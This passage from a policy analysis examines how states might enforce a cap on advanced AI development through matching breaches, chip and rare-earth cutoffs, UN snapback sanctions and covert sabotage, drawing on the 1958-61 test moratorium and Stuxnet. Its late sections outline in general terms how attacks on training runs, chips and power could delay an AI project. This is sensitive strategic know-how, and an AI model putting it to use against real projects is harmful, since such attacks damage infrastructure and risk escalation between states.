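Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, studied these incentives for RAND, an American policy research organization. In their model, two countries each choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that reaches AGI first receives a prize A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates,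 the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both suffer harm c when AGI arrives, from misuse, loss of control or great-power conflict.

Starting from mutual restraint, a country gains by accelerating alone if

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c.

RAND gives no values for these quantities, so take A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.25 as an illustration. Each country's expected payoff is then:

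| | Rival keeps the baseline pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the baseline pace | 60 | 40 − c |
| Accelerate | 80 − c | 60 − c |

If c is 10, a country that accelerates alone gets 70 instead of 60. Both accelerate and get 50 each, although both would have preferred mutual restraint. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the title. If c is 30, accelerating alone brings only 50, so mutual restraint is stable. Mutual acceleration is stable too, since a country whose rival accelerates gets 30 by following and 10 by holding back. The countries then face a coordination problem, in which each needs to be confident that the other will hold back.

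In both cases, following an accelerating rival is worth 20 more than holding back, so the threat to match is always credible. This result assumes that one accelerating country produces the whole of c and that a second adds no danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two racers made a catastrophe more likely than one did.

If the second racer adds as much danger as the first, a country that puts the danger, c, at 10 will follow a breacher, but one that puts it at 30 won't. The countries that would carry out the threat are then the ones that would be tempted to breach the cap themselves. The worst case for a cap is when a breacher that puts the danger at 10 faces an enforcer that puts it at 30, because the breacher gains by accelerating and the enforcer doesn't follow. The RAND model can't produce this outcome, because in it both countries assess the risks in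 the same way.

A second version of the model has many rounds, and AGI may arrive in any of them. Until it does, the countries earn interim returns from ordinary progress. RAND examines a strategy called the grim trigger, in which both countries hold back until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. Applied to a cap, this means answering a breach by abandoning the cap permanently. The threat works best when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and when interim returns are higher if both countries hold back than if both race.

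Whether the cap holds depends heavily on how soon AGI is likely to arrive. Suppose the numbers above stay the same, with c at 10, and each country earns 3 a round when both hold back, 2 when both race and 5 when it races alone. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, a breacher loses 19 and gains 4.7, so the cap holds easily. If the chance is 50%, the loss is 11 and the gain is 11.5, so the cap fails. The rival responds one round after a breach, so a round is roughly the time it takes to notice a breach and match it. A slower enforcer makes rounds longer, which makes AGI more likely to arrive before the punishment.

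In every version of the game, a country that believes its rival will accelerate wants to accelerate too. Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation requires ways for each side to show that it is holding back. False alarms are dangerous for the same reason. If an enforcer exceeds the cap in response to a breach that never happened, it ends a working cap, and its rival will see a real breach.

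### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

Matching breakout has happened at least once, with nuclear tests. According to the National Security Archive, the Soviet Union announced at the end of March 1958 that it was halting its tests, which put Washington under heavy pressure to do the same. The resulting moratorium lasted from November 1958 to September 1961, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, while negotiators argued over a permanent ban. The prospect of matching kept this cap in place without a treaty or inspectors. Khrushchev said in 1960 that if any nation broke the moratorium, others would be "forced to take the same road."

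His own government broke the testing moratorium. According to *Summary of Print Volume VII*, from the State Department's official history of American foreign policy, Moscow announced on August 30, 1961 that it was resuming nuclear tests. After many months of secret preparation, it set off more than 40 nuclear explosions in about two months, most of them in the atmosphere.

The first American response was quick. On September 5, after three Soviet tests, *Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests* (Kennedy, 1961) announced an order for tests "in the laboratory and underground, with no fallout." Kennedy's offer to ban all tests that produced fallout remained open until September 9. The first American explosion, a small one, followed on September 15, two weeks after the first Soviet one, but by then Washington had announced ten Soviet tests, three of them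 in the megaton range.

Matching the Soviet tests in kind took much longer. The United States didn't test in the atmosphere again until April 25, 1962, nearly eight months after the breach. Part of the delay was political. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Atomic Energy Commission wanted to resume atmospheric tests, but Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, thought the country would be safe without them. British Prime Minister Harold Macmillan, whose permission Kennedy needed to use Christmas Island in the Pacific, didn't think a Soviet breach obliged the United States to respond in kind.

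The United States could risk the wait because the Soviet lead wasn't decisive. In his televised address *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (White House, 1962), Kennedy said the Soviet tests alone had not given Moscow nuclear superiority. They had provided data that Soviet laboratories could use over the next two or three years, and he worried about what further tests might add if the West stood still. He also thought matching the tests was fairly safe, since he expected the fallout to add only about 1% to natural background radiation. A breach that leads to superintelligence would probably create a decisive lead, and matching it would probably be dangerous.

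The threat didn't deter Moscow, which broke the moratorium knowing what would follow, perhaps partly because it didn't value the moratorium much. The Soviet negotiator Semyon Tsarapkin said his country had resumed testing because the United States was ahead in weapons development and could not be allowed to stay there. A state that believes a cap keeps it in second place may lose nothing from an open race. In the monthly example, its loss after matching would be close to 0 instead of 2, so even a very long race wouldn't deter it.

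Matching the Soviet tests didn't stop them either. Kennedy offered to cancel the American atmospheric series if Moscow signed a test ban with inspections before the series began, but Moscow declined. In March 1962, the N.Z. Press Association's *Kennedy Prefers Treaty To Tests* reported that Khrushchev had warned that American atmospheric tests would bring new Soviet ones. The Soviet Union held another series later that year.

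The American tests did deny Moscow a one-sided advantage, and perhaps persuaded it that it could not get one by stalling. The treaty that banned all but underground tests followed in 1963. It is unclear how much the American tests contributed to it, because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both sides in the meantime. But the negotiators plainly expected to need to respond in kind again. The United States gave up a clause allowing peaceful explosions in return for the Soviets accepting a right to withdraw from the treaty.

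### Keeping a reserve

A state that wants to match a breach within weeks has to prepare while the cap is still in force. It needs chips it can switch to the forbidden work, researchers who know how to do that work, and enough preliminary research to avoid starting from nothing.

The chips can serve customers of permitted models until the government needs them, although the customers would then lose their service. But a reserve of fixed size would quickly become small compared with the largest data centers. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace continued, a reserve equal to today's largest data center would have one-eighth the capacity of the largest one in 21 months. A cap on compute would slow this growth, but a cap that only banned recursion might not.

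People are harder to keep in reserve. In his 1962 address, Kennedy rejected another moratorium with preparations held on standby, saying that top scientists would not keep concentrating on an experiment that might never take place. His government had studied the option and found it "impossible of execution." Yet in January 1963 he suspended underground tests during treaty talks and promised, in *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada* (Kennedy, 1963), to maintain "the capability and readiness to resume." After the treaty, the United States stayed ready to resume atmospheric tests until the mid-1970s, converting three aircraft into flying laboratories and running regular practice missions.

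It probably helped that underground tests remained legal, because the weapons laboratories still had real work to do. An AI cap would also leave researchers plenty to do on permitted models, and much of what they learned would carry over, but they would get no practice with the forbidden methods themselves. A state that has never run an intelligence recursion can't be sure that its reserve would work, and it can't rehearse a recursion without breaking the cap.

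The other difficulty is that a reserve can look like preparation for a breach. Early in 1962, Time reported that Kennedy was demanding inspections to catch Soviet preparations for tests as well as the tests themselves. That was reasonable after the surprise of 1961, but the readiness he promised a year later would have looked just as suspicious to a Soviet inspector. Matching a breach and starting one both require spare chips and a team that studies how to automate AI research. A reserve strengthens the threat of retaliation by shortening m, but it also shortens the owner's path to a breach, so a nervous rival may build its own reserve or decide to breach the cap first.

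States could reduce the suspicion by declaring their reserves and agreeing on a maximum size. Inspectors could then check that the chips were still serving customers. The research would be harder to check, because a plan for matching a recursion might look the same as a plan for starting one.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

Even with a reserve, some states could match a breach much faster than others. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) compared Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They used the number and size of cooling units visible in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use, and combined this with estimates of Huawei's chip sales. They concluded that Horinger had the computing capacity of about 81,000 Nvidia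 H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 has about 14 times the central estimate.

How much this matters depends on the size of the job. At the rate of 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations per chip per day used earlier, and with a whole site working on a single training run, the times would be roughly:

| Size of run | Colossus 2 | Horinger |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | 2.5 days | 5 weeks |
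| 10²⁷ operations | 25 days | almost a year |

China could therefore match a breach of one 10²⁶-operation run fairly quickly. It would struggle to match a much larger run or a full recursion, and it could not close the gap quickly. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, and its buildings have taken about two years on average to get from the start of shell construction to nearly full operation.

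National figures also show a wide gap between the two countries, and they matter because a state could spread its work over several data centers. In the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China had 15%. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expected Huawei to produce about 25 times less computing capacity than Nvidia, partly because of American export controls. The gap looks smaller in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), which puts total data center power at 56 gigawatts in the United States and over 24 in China, but those totals include data centers that aren't built for AI.

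The threat to match a breach is therefore much stronger coming from the United States than from China. The United States could probably overtake China if China broke a cap, but China might fall further behind every month if the United States broke one, and Washington would know that. A cap enforced only by matching would restrain the weaker side more, which gives Beijing a reason to want other penalties, or to reject the cap as Moscow rejected the moratorium.

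### Fast following

A state that can't build enough to match a breach might copy the breacher's model instead. It could steal the weights, which would spare it the cost of training, or train its own model on that model's answers, which is called distillation. Everlyn and colleagues describe Chinese models as at the frontier of the global race, so a state with far fewer chips isn't always far behind in capability. Abraham and colleagues note that laggards may benefit from the leader's efforts, and that a large enough second-mover advantage would change the game they model.

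A state that expects a rival to steal its superintelligence within weeks has less reason to build it. In the illustrative numbers, the temptation to accelerate alone was 20 when the runner-up's prize was 20. If theft raised that prize to 70, the temptation would fall to 0.25 × (100 − 70) = 7.5. This is below even the lower value of c, so the state would no longer gain from a breach.

But copying would be harder in the case that matters most, when a government is running a secret recursion. Distillation requires access to the model, which that government would be unlikely to sell. A rival would have to steal the model, and the copy would be only as good as the original was on the day of the theft. If research is moving at ten times the normal pace, a copy that takes a month to steal and install is already ten months of normal progress out of date. The thief also needs enough chips to run the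 model at scale, so its shortage of compute would still hold it back.

Stealing a powerful AI instead of building one doesn't remove the fear that undermines matching, either. The enforcer would be running a system that it didn't design and may not know how to control. A government that refused to build such a system because of the danger would have similar reasons not to run a stolen one.

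## Sanctions and cutoffs of chips and materials

A shortage of computing power would hold back a state that wanted to match a breach, and an enforcer can try to impose the same shortage on the breacher. It can stop selling or renting out chips, or withhold the machines and materials needed to make them. These measures are mostly denial, whereas tariffs and frozen assets are punishment.

### Who can withhold what

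AI hardware depends on a few suppliers, most of them in the United States or allied countries. The main exception is rare earths, 17 metals used in products such as strong magnets. China refines more than 90% of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). The last column gives rough estimates of how soon a cutoff would start to slow an AI project.

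| Input | Main suppliers | Who can withhold it | Time to take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented computing power | Data centers abroad | United States, host countries | Days |
| AI chips | Nvidia (design), TSMC (fabrication) | United States, Taiwan | Months |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | Months |
| Machines that print the finest chip features | ASML | Netherlands, United States | Years |
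| Rare earths | Chinese refiners | China | Months to years |

The United States appears so often because its export law reaches foreign companies. Under the foreign direct product rule, it claims authority over goods made abroad with certain American technology, so it can forbid TSMC, a Taiwanese company, from making advanced chips for a Chinese customer. In October 2025 China wrote similar rules for rare earths. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) noted that their terms resembled the American ones but covered a wide range of commercial goods, whether or not they were related to national security.

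### How long a cutoff takes

Apart from ending rentals, these measures only stop the breacher from adding computing power.

Suppose a project's computing power would otherwise double every seven months, the pace Epoch AI found for the largest data center, and that twice the computing power makes research go twice as fast. That is roughly right for a recursion, since the AI researchers and their experiments both run on chips. If a total embargo begins on the first day, a project that would have taken T months takes

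10.1 × (2^(T/7) − 1)

months instead, where 10.1 is 7 divided by the natural logarithm of 2.

| Without an embargo | With an embargo | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.05 months | 1.5 days |
| 6 months | 8.2 months | 2.2 months |
| 12 months | 23 months | 11 months |
| 24 months | 99 months | 75 months |

An embargo barely delays the fast projects that an enforcer has most reason to fear, though it delays slow ones a lot. The calculation also overstates the longer delays because it leaves out smuggling, the breacher's own chip factories, and better algorithms that let the same chips do more.

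The breacher can also take chips from other users. If its project runs on a quarter of the country's AI chips, commandeering the rest would quadruple its computing power, the same increase as 14 months of normal growth. That would disrupt every business that relies on AI, but a government willing to break a cap might accept that.

An enforcer can avoid the delay by starting the embargo years before any breach, so that the rival already has fewer chips if it breaches the cap. The United States has more or less done this to China.

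### American chip controls and their leaks

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes a clear but often interrupted trend toward tighter controls. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips, and four months later the Trump administration said it would not enforce the scheme.

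In January 2026 Washington loosened the controls. According to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a data center vendor's summary, the government began reviewing exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, subject to a 25% tariff and a limit on volume. The rule in the Federal Register also required an outside laboratory to test every shipment. A chip embargo carries little risk of war, but it costs American companies sales, which are part of K, the enforcer's own loss from responding. The H200 decision suggests that this loss can be enough to weaken Washington's will.

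Smuggling is one of the two main ways the controls have leaked. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If most of those chips were as powerful as an H100, they would provide more computing capacity than the Horinger data center.

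The other way around chip export controls is to rent the chips. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits* explains that since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to a third country. It was less clear whether a Chinese company could rent chips that someone else owned. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) mentions a report that another company ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor, Malaysia.

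A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 targets these rentals. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center in the world if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies based in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the Commerce Department's measure of computing power, or about 760 H100 chips. At the rate used earlier, that many chips would need about a year for a training run of 10²⁵ operations. Linked data centers count as one, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by splitting a customer's work among connected sites. The rule also requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

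Switching off a rented chip takes almost no time, but the rule gives data centers that already serve Chinese customers 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. If a recursion took six months, that grace period would use up half the time an enforcer had to respond.

The best evidence of what a full cutoff would do comes from Moonshot, one of China's leading AI developers. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that the company releases a major model about every six months and expects that gap to grow to a year or longer if it loses all overseas computing power. If releases track progress, a cutoff would at least halve Moonshot's pace. The sources are unnamed, and the company may have reasons to exaggerate the harm or play it down.

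Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, had planned to release a model with about 3 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in November. The Business Times reports that the model is late partly because American companies have become better at blocking distillation, and that the new rule could delay it into 2027. Meanwhile, Z.AI released a model a quarter of that size and says it performs as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. An embargo gives developers a strong reason to make smaller models perform as well as larger ones. Chip controls also work better when labs protect their models from distillation, which could undercut the controls, as Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) points out.

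An enforcer can cut off a Chinese customer's access to rented chips in Johor on the day of a breach, but it can't reach chips already sold or smuggled to Shanghai. Washington restricted rentals in November 2026, when there was no cap to break. That slowed Chinese developers immediately but used up much of the fastest economic response Washington would have had to a later breach.

### China's rare-earth controls

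China has built up its export controls in stages. Pillsbury's *China suspends export controls*, another law firm's summary, lists a December 2024 ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in electronics, to the United States. Beijing began requiring licenses to export seven rare earths in April 2025 and greatly expanded its controls on October 9. The European Parliament's *China's rare-earth export restrictions* (2025) describes the April and October controls as a response to American tariffs.

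CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) translates one of the October rules. Under the rule, a company outside China would need Chinese permission to export certain magnets and other components if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. Beijing would decide case by case on exports for developing or making advanced chips, and for research on AI with potential military uses. It would generally refuse exports for military use.

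President Trump answered within a day by threatening an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Three weeks later he met Xi Jinping in South Korea, and both sides backed down. FDD's *China Pauses Some Rare Earth Export Curbs While Retaining Levers of Control* (2025) explains that Beijing delayed the October controls for a year after Washington promised to suspend a new rule extending export controls to subsidiaries of sanctioned Chinese companies. China's rules for foreign-made goods had not yet taken effect, so Beijing got this concession largely with a threat.

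On November 9, 2026, China extended its suspension of new rare earth controls by only two months, to January 10, 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) reports that China later extended the suspension of its gallium and germanium ban to January 27. The licensing rules from April 2025 stayed in force throughout.

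A rare-earth cutoff in response to an American breach would do little to slow the project, because installed chips don't need new magnets. A shortage would first hit carmakers and arms manufacturers, and would reach data centers only later, through the makers of cooling fans, disk drives and chipmaking machines. The cutoff would therefore serve mainly as punishment, but it can do damage quickly. In May 2025, weeks after the first licensing rules, Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week because it lacked magnets. A cutoff also hurts bystanders. European Parliament researchers say the controls have harmed the EU.

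China earns little from rare earths compared with its other exports, so it loses little by withholding them unless the other side retaliates. The same is true of American chip controls. Each government has to include the other's likely response in K, and since October 2025 Washington has known that it could lose its supply of magnets if it imposes a new chip restriction.

### Why a threat in use deters less

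A government that has already restricted chips or minerals has shown it is able and willing to do so. That raises p, the breacher's estimate of the chance of a response. But breaking the cap can't cost the breacher access it has already lost, so existing restrictions reduce C, its loss from an answered breach.

Suppose a breach would bring a gain of G = 100, and that losing all trade with the enforcer would cost the breacher 300. Using the earlier formula, p > G / (G + C), the required chance of a response is:

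| Trade already cut off | Loss still to come (C) | Required chance of a response |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 25% |
| 50% | 150 | 40% |
| 80% | 60 | 62.5% |
| 95% | 15 | 87% |

Some use of sanctions can still strengthen deterrence. If an untested enforcer seems only 20% likely to respond, its threat fails even though it can still withhold all the trade, worth 300. If cutting off half the trade convinces the breacher that the enforcer is 60% likely to cut off the rest, the threat works. But an enforcer that has already cut off 95% has too little left to deter the breacher, even if it seems 85% likely to respond.

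At that point, restoring trade on condition that the rival keeps the cap works better. With full restoration, the rival again has the 300 to lose, so the required chance of a response falls from 87% to 25%. Restoring trade also rewards the rival for complying, which a threat alone doesn't do.

The threat of a cutoff works only if the rival believes that complying will protect it. Suppose the rival sees a 60% chance that the enforcer will cut off trade again even if it complies, for reasons unrelated to AI. Keeping the cap then carries an expected loss of 180. A certain cutoff adds only 120 to that loss, so the chance of a cutoff needed to deter a breach rises to 45%. A government that imposes sanctions over many disputes therefore weakens its threat in each of them.

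Restoring chip sales as a reward for keeping the cap would also make any later breach faster. If the enforcer sells the rival a million chips, the rival will still have them after it breaches the cap. Rented computing power and access to export markets are safer rewards because the enforcer can withdraw them.

### How often sanctions succeed

The best-known count of how often sanctions succeed is in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott. It scores each case from 1 to 4 for how far the sanctioning state got what it wanted and from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed, and counts the case as a success if the two scores multiply to 9 or more. In the 2007 edition, 70 of 204 cases, or 34%, were successes. Sanctions succeeded in 51% of cases when the goal was a modest change of policy, but in 31% when it was to impair the target's military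 potential, which is probably the closest category to enforcing an AI cap.

Robert Pape thought the true success rate was far lower. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), he reexamined the 40 successes among the 115 cases in an earlier edition and accepted only 5, about 4% of the total. He attributed 18 of the others to the use of force, found no evidence that the target had conceded in 8, decided that 6 did not meet his definition of economic sanctions, and considered 3 unclear. Elliott replied that Pape had set the wrong test by asking whether sanctions could replace force, when governments usually combine them with other kinds of pressure. If Pape is right, sanctions would rarely persuade a party breaching a cap to stop unless the enforcer also made a believable threat of something worse.

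Both counts consist mostly of sanctions that governments imposed, which may make economic pressure look weaker than it is. Suppose 100 governments face a credible threat of sanctions. Sixty give in at once, and 13 of the other 40 give in after the sanctions begin. Economic pressure worked 73% of the time, but a historian who studied only the imposed sanctions would find a success rate of about a third.

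Daniel Drezner found evidence of this effect in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003). Many American attempts at economic coercion ended at the threat stage, and these won significantly larger concessions than those that went on to sanctions. The rare-earth dispute of October 2025 fits this pattern, and the American concession was also modest.

A threat to enforce an AI cap would probably do worse than Drezner's average. In an earlier book, *The Sanctions Paradox*, he argued that states concede less to adversaries because they expect more disputes with them and fear that giving in will invite further demands. Washington and Beijing expect more disputes with each other. Governments are also more willing to sanction adversaries than friends, so they tend to use sanctions where sanctions work least well.

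American chip controls are hard to judge by any of these counts, because they don't depend on China conceding anything. They succeed to the extent that they leave China with less computing power, so the gap between Horinger and Colossus 2 is better evidence of how well they work than the overall record of sanctions.

### The snapback clause in the Iran nuclear deal

Sanctions approved by the UN Security Council bind every member state, but any of the five permanent members can veto them. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran found a way around this. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions, and Resolution 2231, published by the United Nations, set out how those sanctions could return:

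1. Any country in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance" by another.
2. The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted.
3. If it didn't pass one, the old sanctions returned automatically.

This process, known as snapback, reversed the effect of the veto. Sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them away, and the United States, Britain or France could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could no longer block the sanctions. The complaining country also didn't have to prove its case to anyone. In the race against breakout time, the clause nearly eliminated the time needed for persuasion and fixed the time for action at 30 days.

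A government still had to decide when to trigger snapback. The United States quit the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although inspectors found Iran in compliance as late as early 2019. Iran began to exceed the limits later that year. The United States tried to trigger snapback in 2020, but most of the Security Council held that it had lost the right to do so by leaving the deal. Britain, France and Germany waited until August 28, 2025, six years after the first violations and less than two months before the clause was due to expire. According to the Arms Control Association's *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran*, they called the violations "clear and deliberate" but hoped to use the 30 days before sanctions returned to negotiate an extension.

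Britain, France and Germany offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its obligations to inspectors and dealt with its highly enriched uranium (Davenport, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, 2025). No agreement followed. On September 19, only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in the Security Council to keep the sanctions lifted. A week later, a Chinese and Russian proposal for a six-month delay also failed, with four votes in favor, nine against and two abstentions (Global Issues, *UN Security Council blocks China-Russia resolution on Iran sanctions*, 2025). The sanctions returned on September 28, as the snapback clause provided.

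The snapback sanctions didn't bring Iran back into compliance. Tehran had halted inspections after the Israeli and American strikes in June, then agreed to an arrangement for resuming them. Less than three weeks later, it said it would suspend that arrangement. Before the strikes it had held 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, and inspectors wanted to know where it was. Ten years earlier, in a statement recorded in the UN resolution on the nuclear deal, Iran had warned that it would treat snapback as grounds to stop honoring the deal. An AI cap would face the same problem if the penalty for a breach led the violator to expel the inspectors.

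By 2025 Iran also had less to lose if a breach triggered the clause, because American sanctions had already deprived it of much of what the deal had promised. Those sanctions came while Iran was complying, so it had less reason to think that keeping the limits would protect it.

Russia and China consider the snapback invalid and say that Resolution 2231 and its restrictions expired in October 2025, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026) found the committee that oversees the sanctions largely paralyzed a year after its return, without a chair or a panel of experts. On September 17, 2026, the two countries vetoed an American proposal to extend independent monitoring of the sanctions, in a vote of 11 to 2 with two abstentions (Massoud, *Russia and China veto US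 draft to extend UN monitoring*, 2026).

The clause kept permanent members from vetoing the return of sanctions, but they could still veto the later decisions needed to carry them out. Iran relied on two friendly permanent members to obstruct those decisions. If the United States or China broke an AI cap, it could veto such decisions itself.

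## Cyberattacks and covert sabotage

An embargo can't stop chips that are already running in the breacher's country, but hackers and disloyal insiders might. Sabotage is the core of MAIM, but it can enforce a cap only if it delays the breacher long enough and the breacher believes that a weapon it has probably never seen would work.

### What sabotage could aim at

In general terms, a saboteur could go after four parts of an AI project.

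| Target | Effect of a successful attack | How the breacher could recover |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model learns badly or not at all | Return to an earlier saved copy |
| Chips | The project loses computing power | Replace the chips or take them from other users |
| Power and cooling | The data center stops | Repair the equipment or move the work elsewhere |
| Trust in the finished model | The government hesitates to use it | Test the model or train it again |

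Hendrycks and colleagues favor sabotage partly because it is easy to deny. Training runs are hard to predict even without bugs, so a developer may not be able to tell an attack from an ordinary failure. They expect some of these attacks to disrupt a project severely with "minimal diplomatic fallout." An enforcer can also adjust sabotage more finely than a missile strike, by slowing a project for a week and then waiting to see whether the breacher backs down. A ruined training run kills nobody, so the breacher's leaders face less pressure to retaliate, especially if their public never hears about it.

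Not every attack has these advantages. Nobody would overlook a cyberattack that shut down a power plant, and Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same policy as evidence that vague threats deter. Such a policy would presumably also deter a government from attacking the power supply of American data centers. Quiet attacks are less likely to start a war, but they are also the easiest for a developer to undo.

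### Restarting after an attack

MIRI explains that developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference long before the end. They could then restart from the last good copy, losing the work done since that copy and the time needed to clean up.

Suppose an attack spoils three weeks of work before anyone notices, and repairs take another week. A recursion that would have taken 26 weeks now takes 30. To delay it much longer, the enforcer has to keep attacking. If the enforcer needs eight weeks after each repair to find another way in, the project makes progress in 8 of every 12 weeks, and six months of work takes nine months. If the enforcer needs only two weeks, the project makes progress in 2 of every 6 weeks, and the same work takes a year and a half.

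The faster rhythm would be hard to keep up, because the victim learns from every attack. Engineers patch the flaw that let the intruder in, managers scrutinize their staff more closely, and the project cuts its most important systems off from the internet. Barnett and Scher list the viability of repeated sabotage among open research questions. But isolation slows the project, because researchers can no longer easily share code or use outside services, so even failed attacks help the enforcer a little.

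Attacks on hardware are limited instead by how many chips they can reach. MIRI notes that a country's AI chips may be of several designs and belong to several organizations, so one attack is unlikely to work on all of them. Operators who spot an attack early can stop it from spreading by switching off the power. Wildeford and Delaney add that a developer could move its training to another site.

A project that lost 11% of its chips in an attack could replace them in about five weeks at the growth rate used earlier, a doubling every seven months. A chip embargo would make the loss permanent, but even then a six-month project would take only about three weeks longer. To double the project's duration, the enforcer would have to destroy half the chips.

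Cutting the power might achieve even less. In 2021, an apparent act of sabotage blacked out Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Zero Day's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* explained that power is easy to restore even when electrical equipment is damaged. The blackout probably did its lasting harm to the centrifuges, which can break apart if they stop too abruptly. Chips have no spinning rotors, so a data center would probably recover faster.

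Sabotage is still useful, though in a more modest role than it has in MAIM. A four-week delay is a poor penalty, but it lengthens breakout time, and the enforcer can use those weeks to persuade its allies or wait for an embargo to take effect.

### What Stuxnet achieved

The main precedent is Stuxnet, a worm (a program that copies itself between computers) that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. According to Van Dine, its designers wanted to slow or halt uranium enrichment at Natanz, where thousands of centrifuges separated out the uranium that can fuel a reactor or a bomb.

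Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, found that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Centrifuges of this model often broke, but not usually in such numbers. The evidence that the Stuxnet worm destroyed them is indirect, because international inspectors counted machines and nobody outside Iran saw the worm break one.

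Estimates of the share of centrifuges destroyed depend on the total used. The Christian Science Monitor gives a peak of 8,692 installed centrifuges in November 2009, which makes the loss about 11.5%. MIRI's figure is 11%. RTÉ puts the loss at 1,000 out of 5,000, or 20%, perhaps because it excludes machines that Iran had installed but was not yet running.

Estimates of the delay differ far more. The security company Kaspersky Lab thought the worm might have set back Iran's progress toward a bomb by five years or more, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?* In a February 2011 follow-up quoted by Iran Times, Albright and colleagues found that Stuxnet delayed the centrifuge program in 2010 and helped slow its expansion, but did not delay the buildup of low-enriched uranium. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, considered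 the evidence of damage circumstantial and inconclusive, and thought the attack might in the end have benefited Tehran.

Assessments of Stuxnet disagree partly because they measure different things. Losing a tenth of the centrifuges is a real loss, but an enforcer cares about how soon its rival will have the forbidden capability, and the stock of enriched uranium is a better measure of that. Stuxnet did very little by that measure. The stockpile kept growing, which is hard to reconcile with Kaspersky's estimate of a five-year delay.

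The best argument that Stuxnet had a larger effect is that Iran was short of parts. Albright and colleagues estimated that Iran might have materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges. It had deployed 9,000 and lost about 1,000 to ordinary breakdowns, which left enough for 2,000 to 5,000 more. The 1,000 that Stuxnet apparently destroyed would then have used up between a fifth and a half of Iran's spare capacity. A breacher that can't buy new chips would be in a similar position, so sabotaging hardware makes more sense alongside an embargo than instead of one.

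Stuxnet also had to stay hidden, which limited the damage. An earlier version targeted only 6 of the 18 groups of centrifuges in one section of the plant. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) says the reason for this restraint is unclear, but that such an attack could have damaged many centrifuges without making the operators suspicious. Slow, hidden damage suits a campaign against a program that will run for years, but an enforcer trying to stop a six-month recursion doesn't have time for it.

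### A model its owner can't trust

Restoring a saved copy works only if the developer knows when the attack began. If investigators find that intruders had access for an unknown period, any copy might contain something harmful. A government in that position may be afraid to use its powerful AI, and some would say the model has lost much of its military value.

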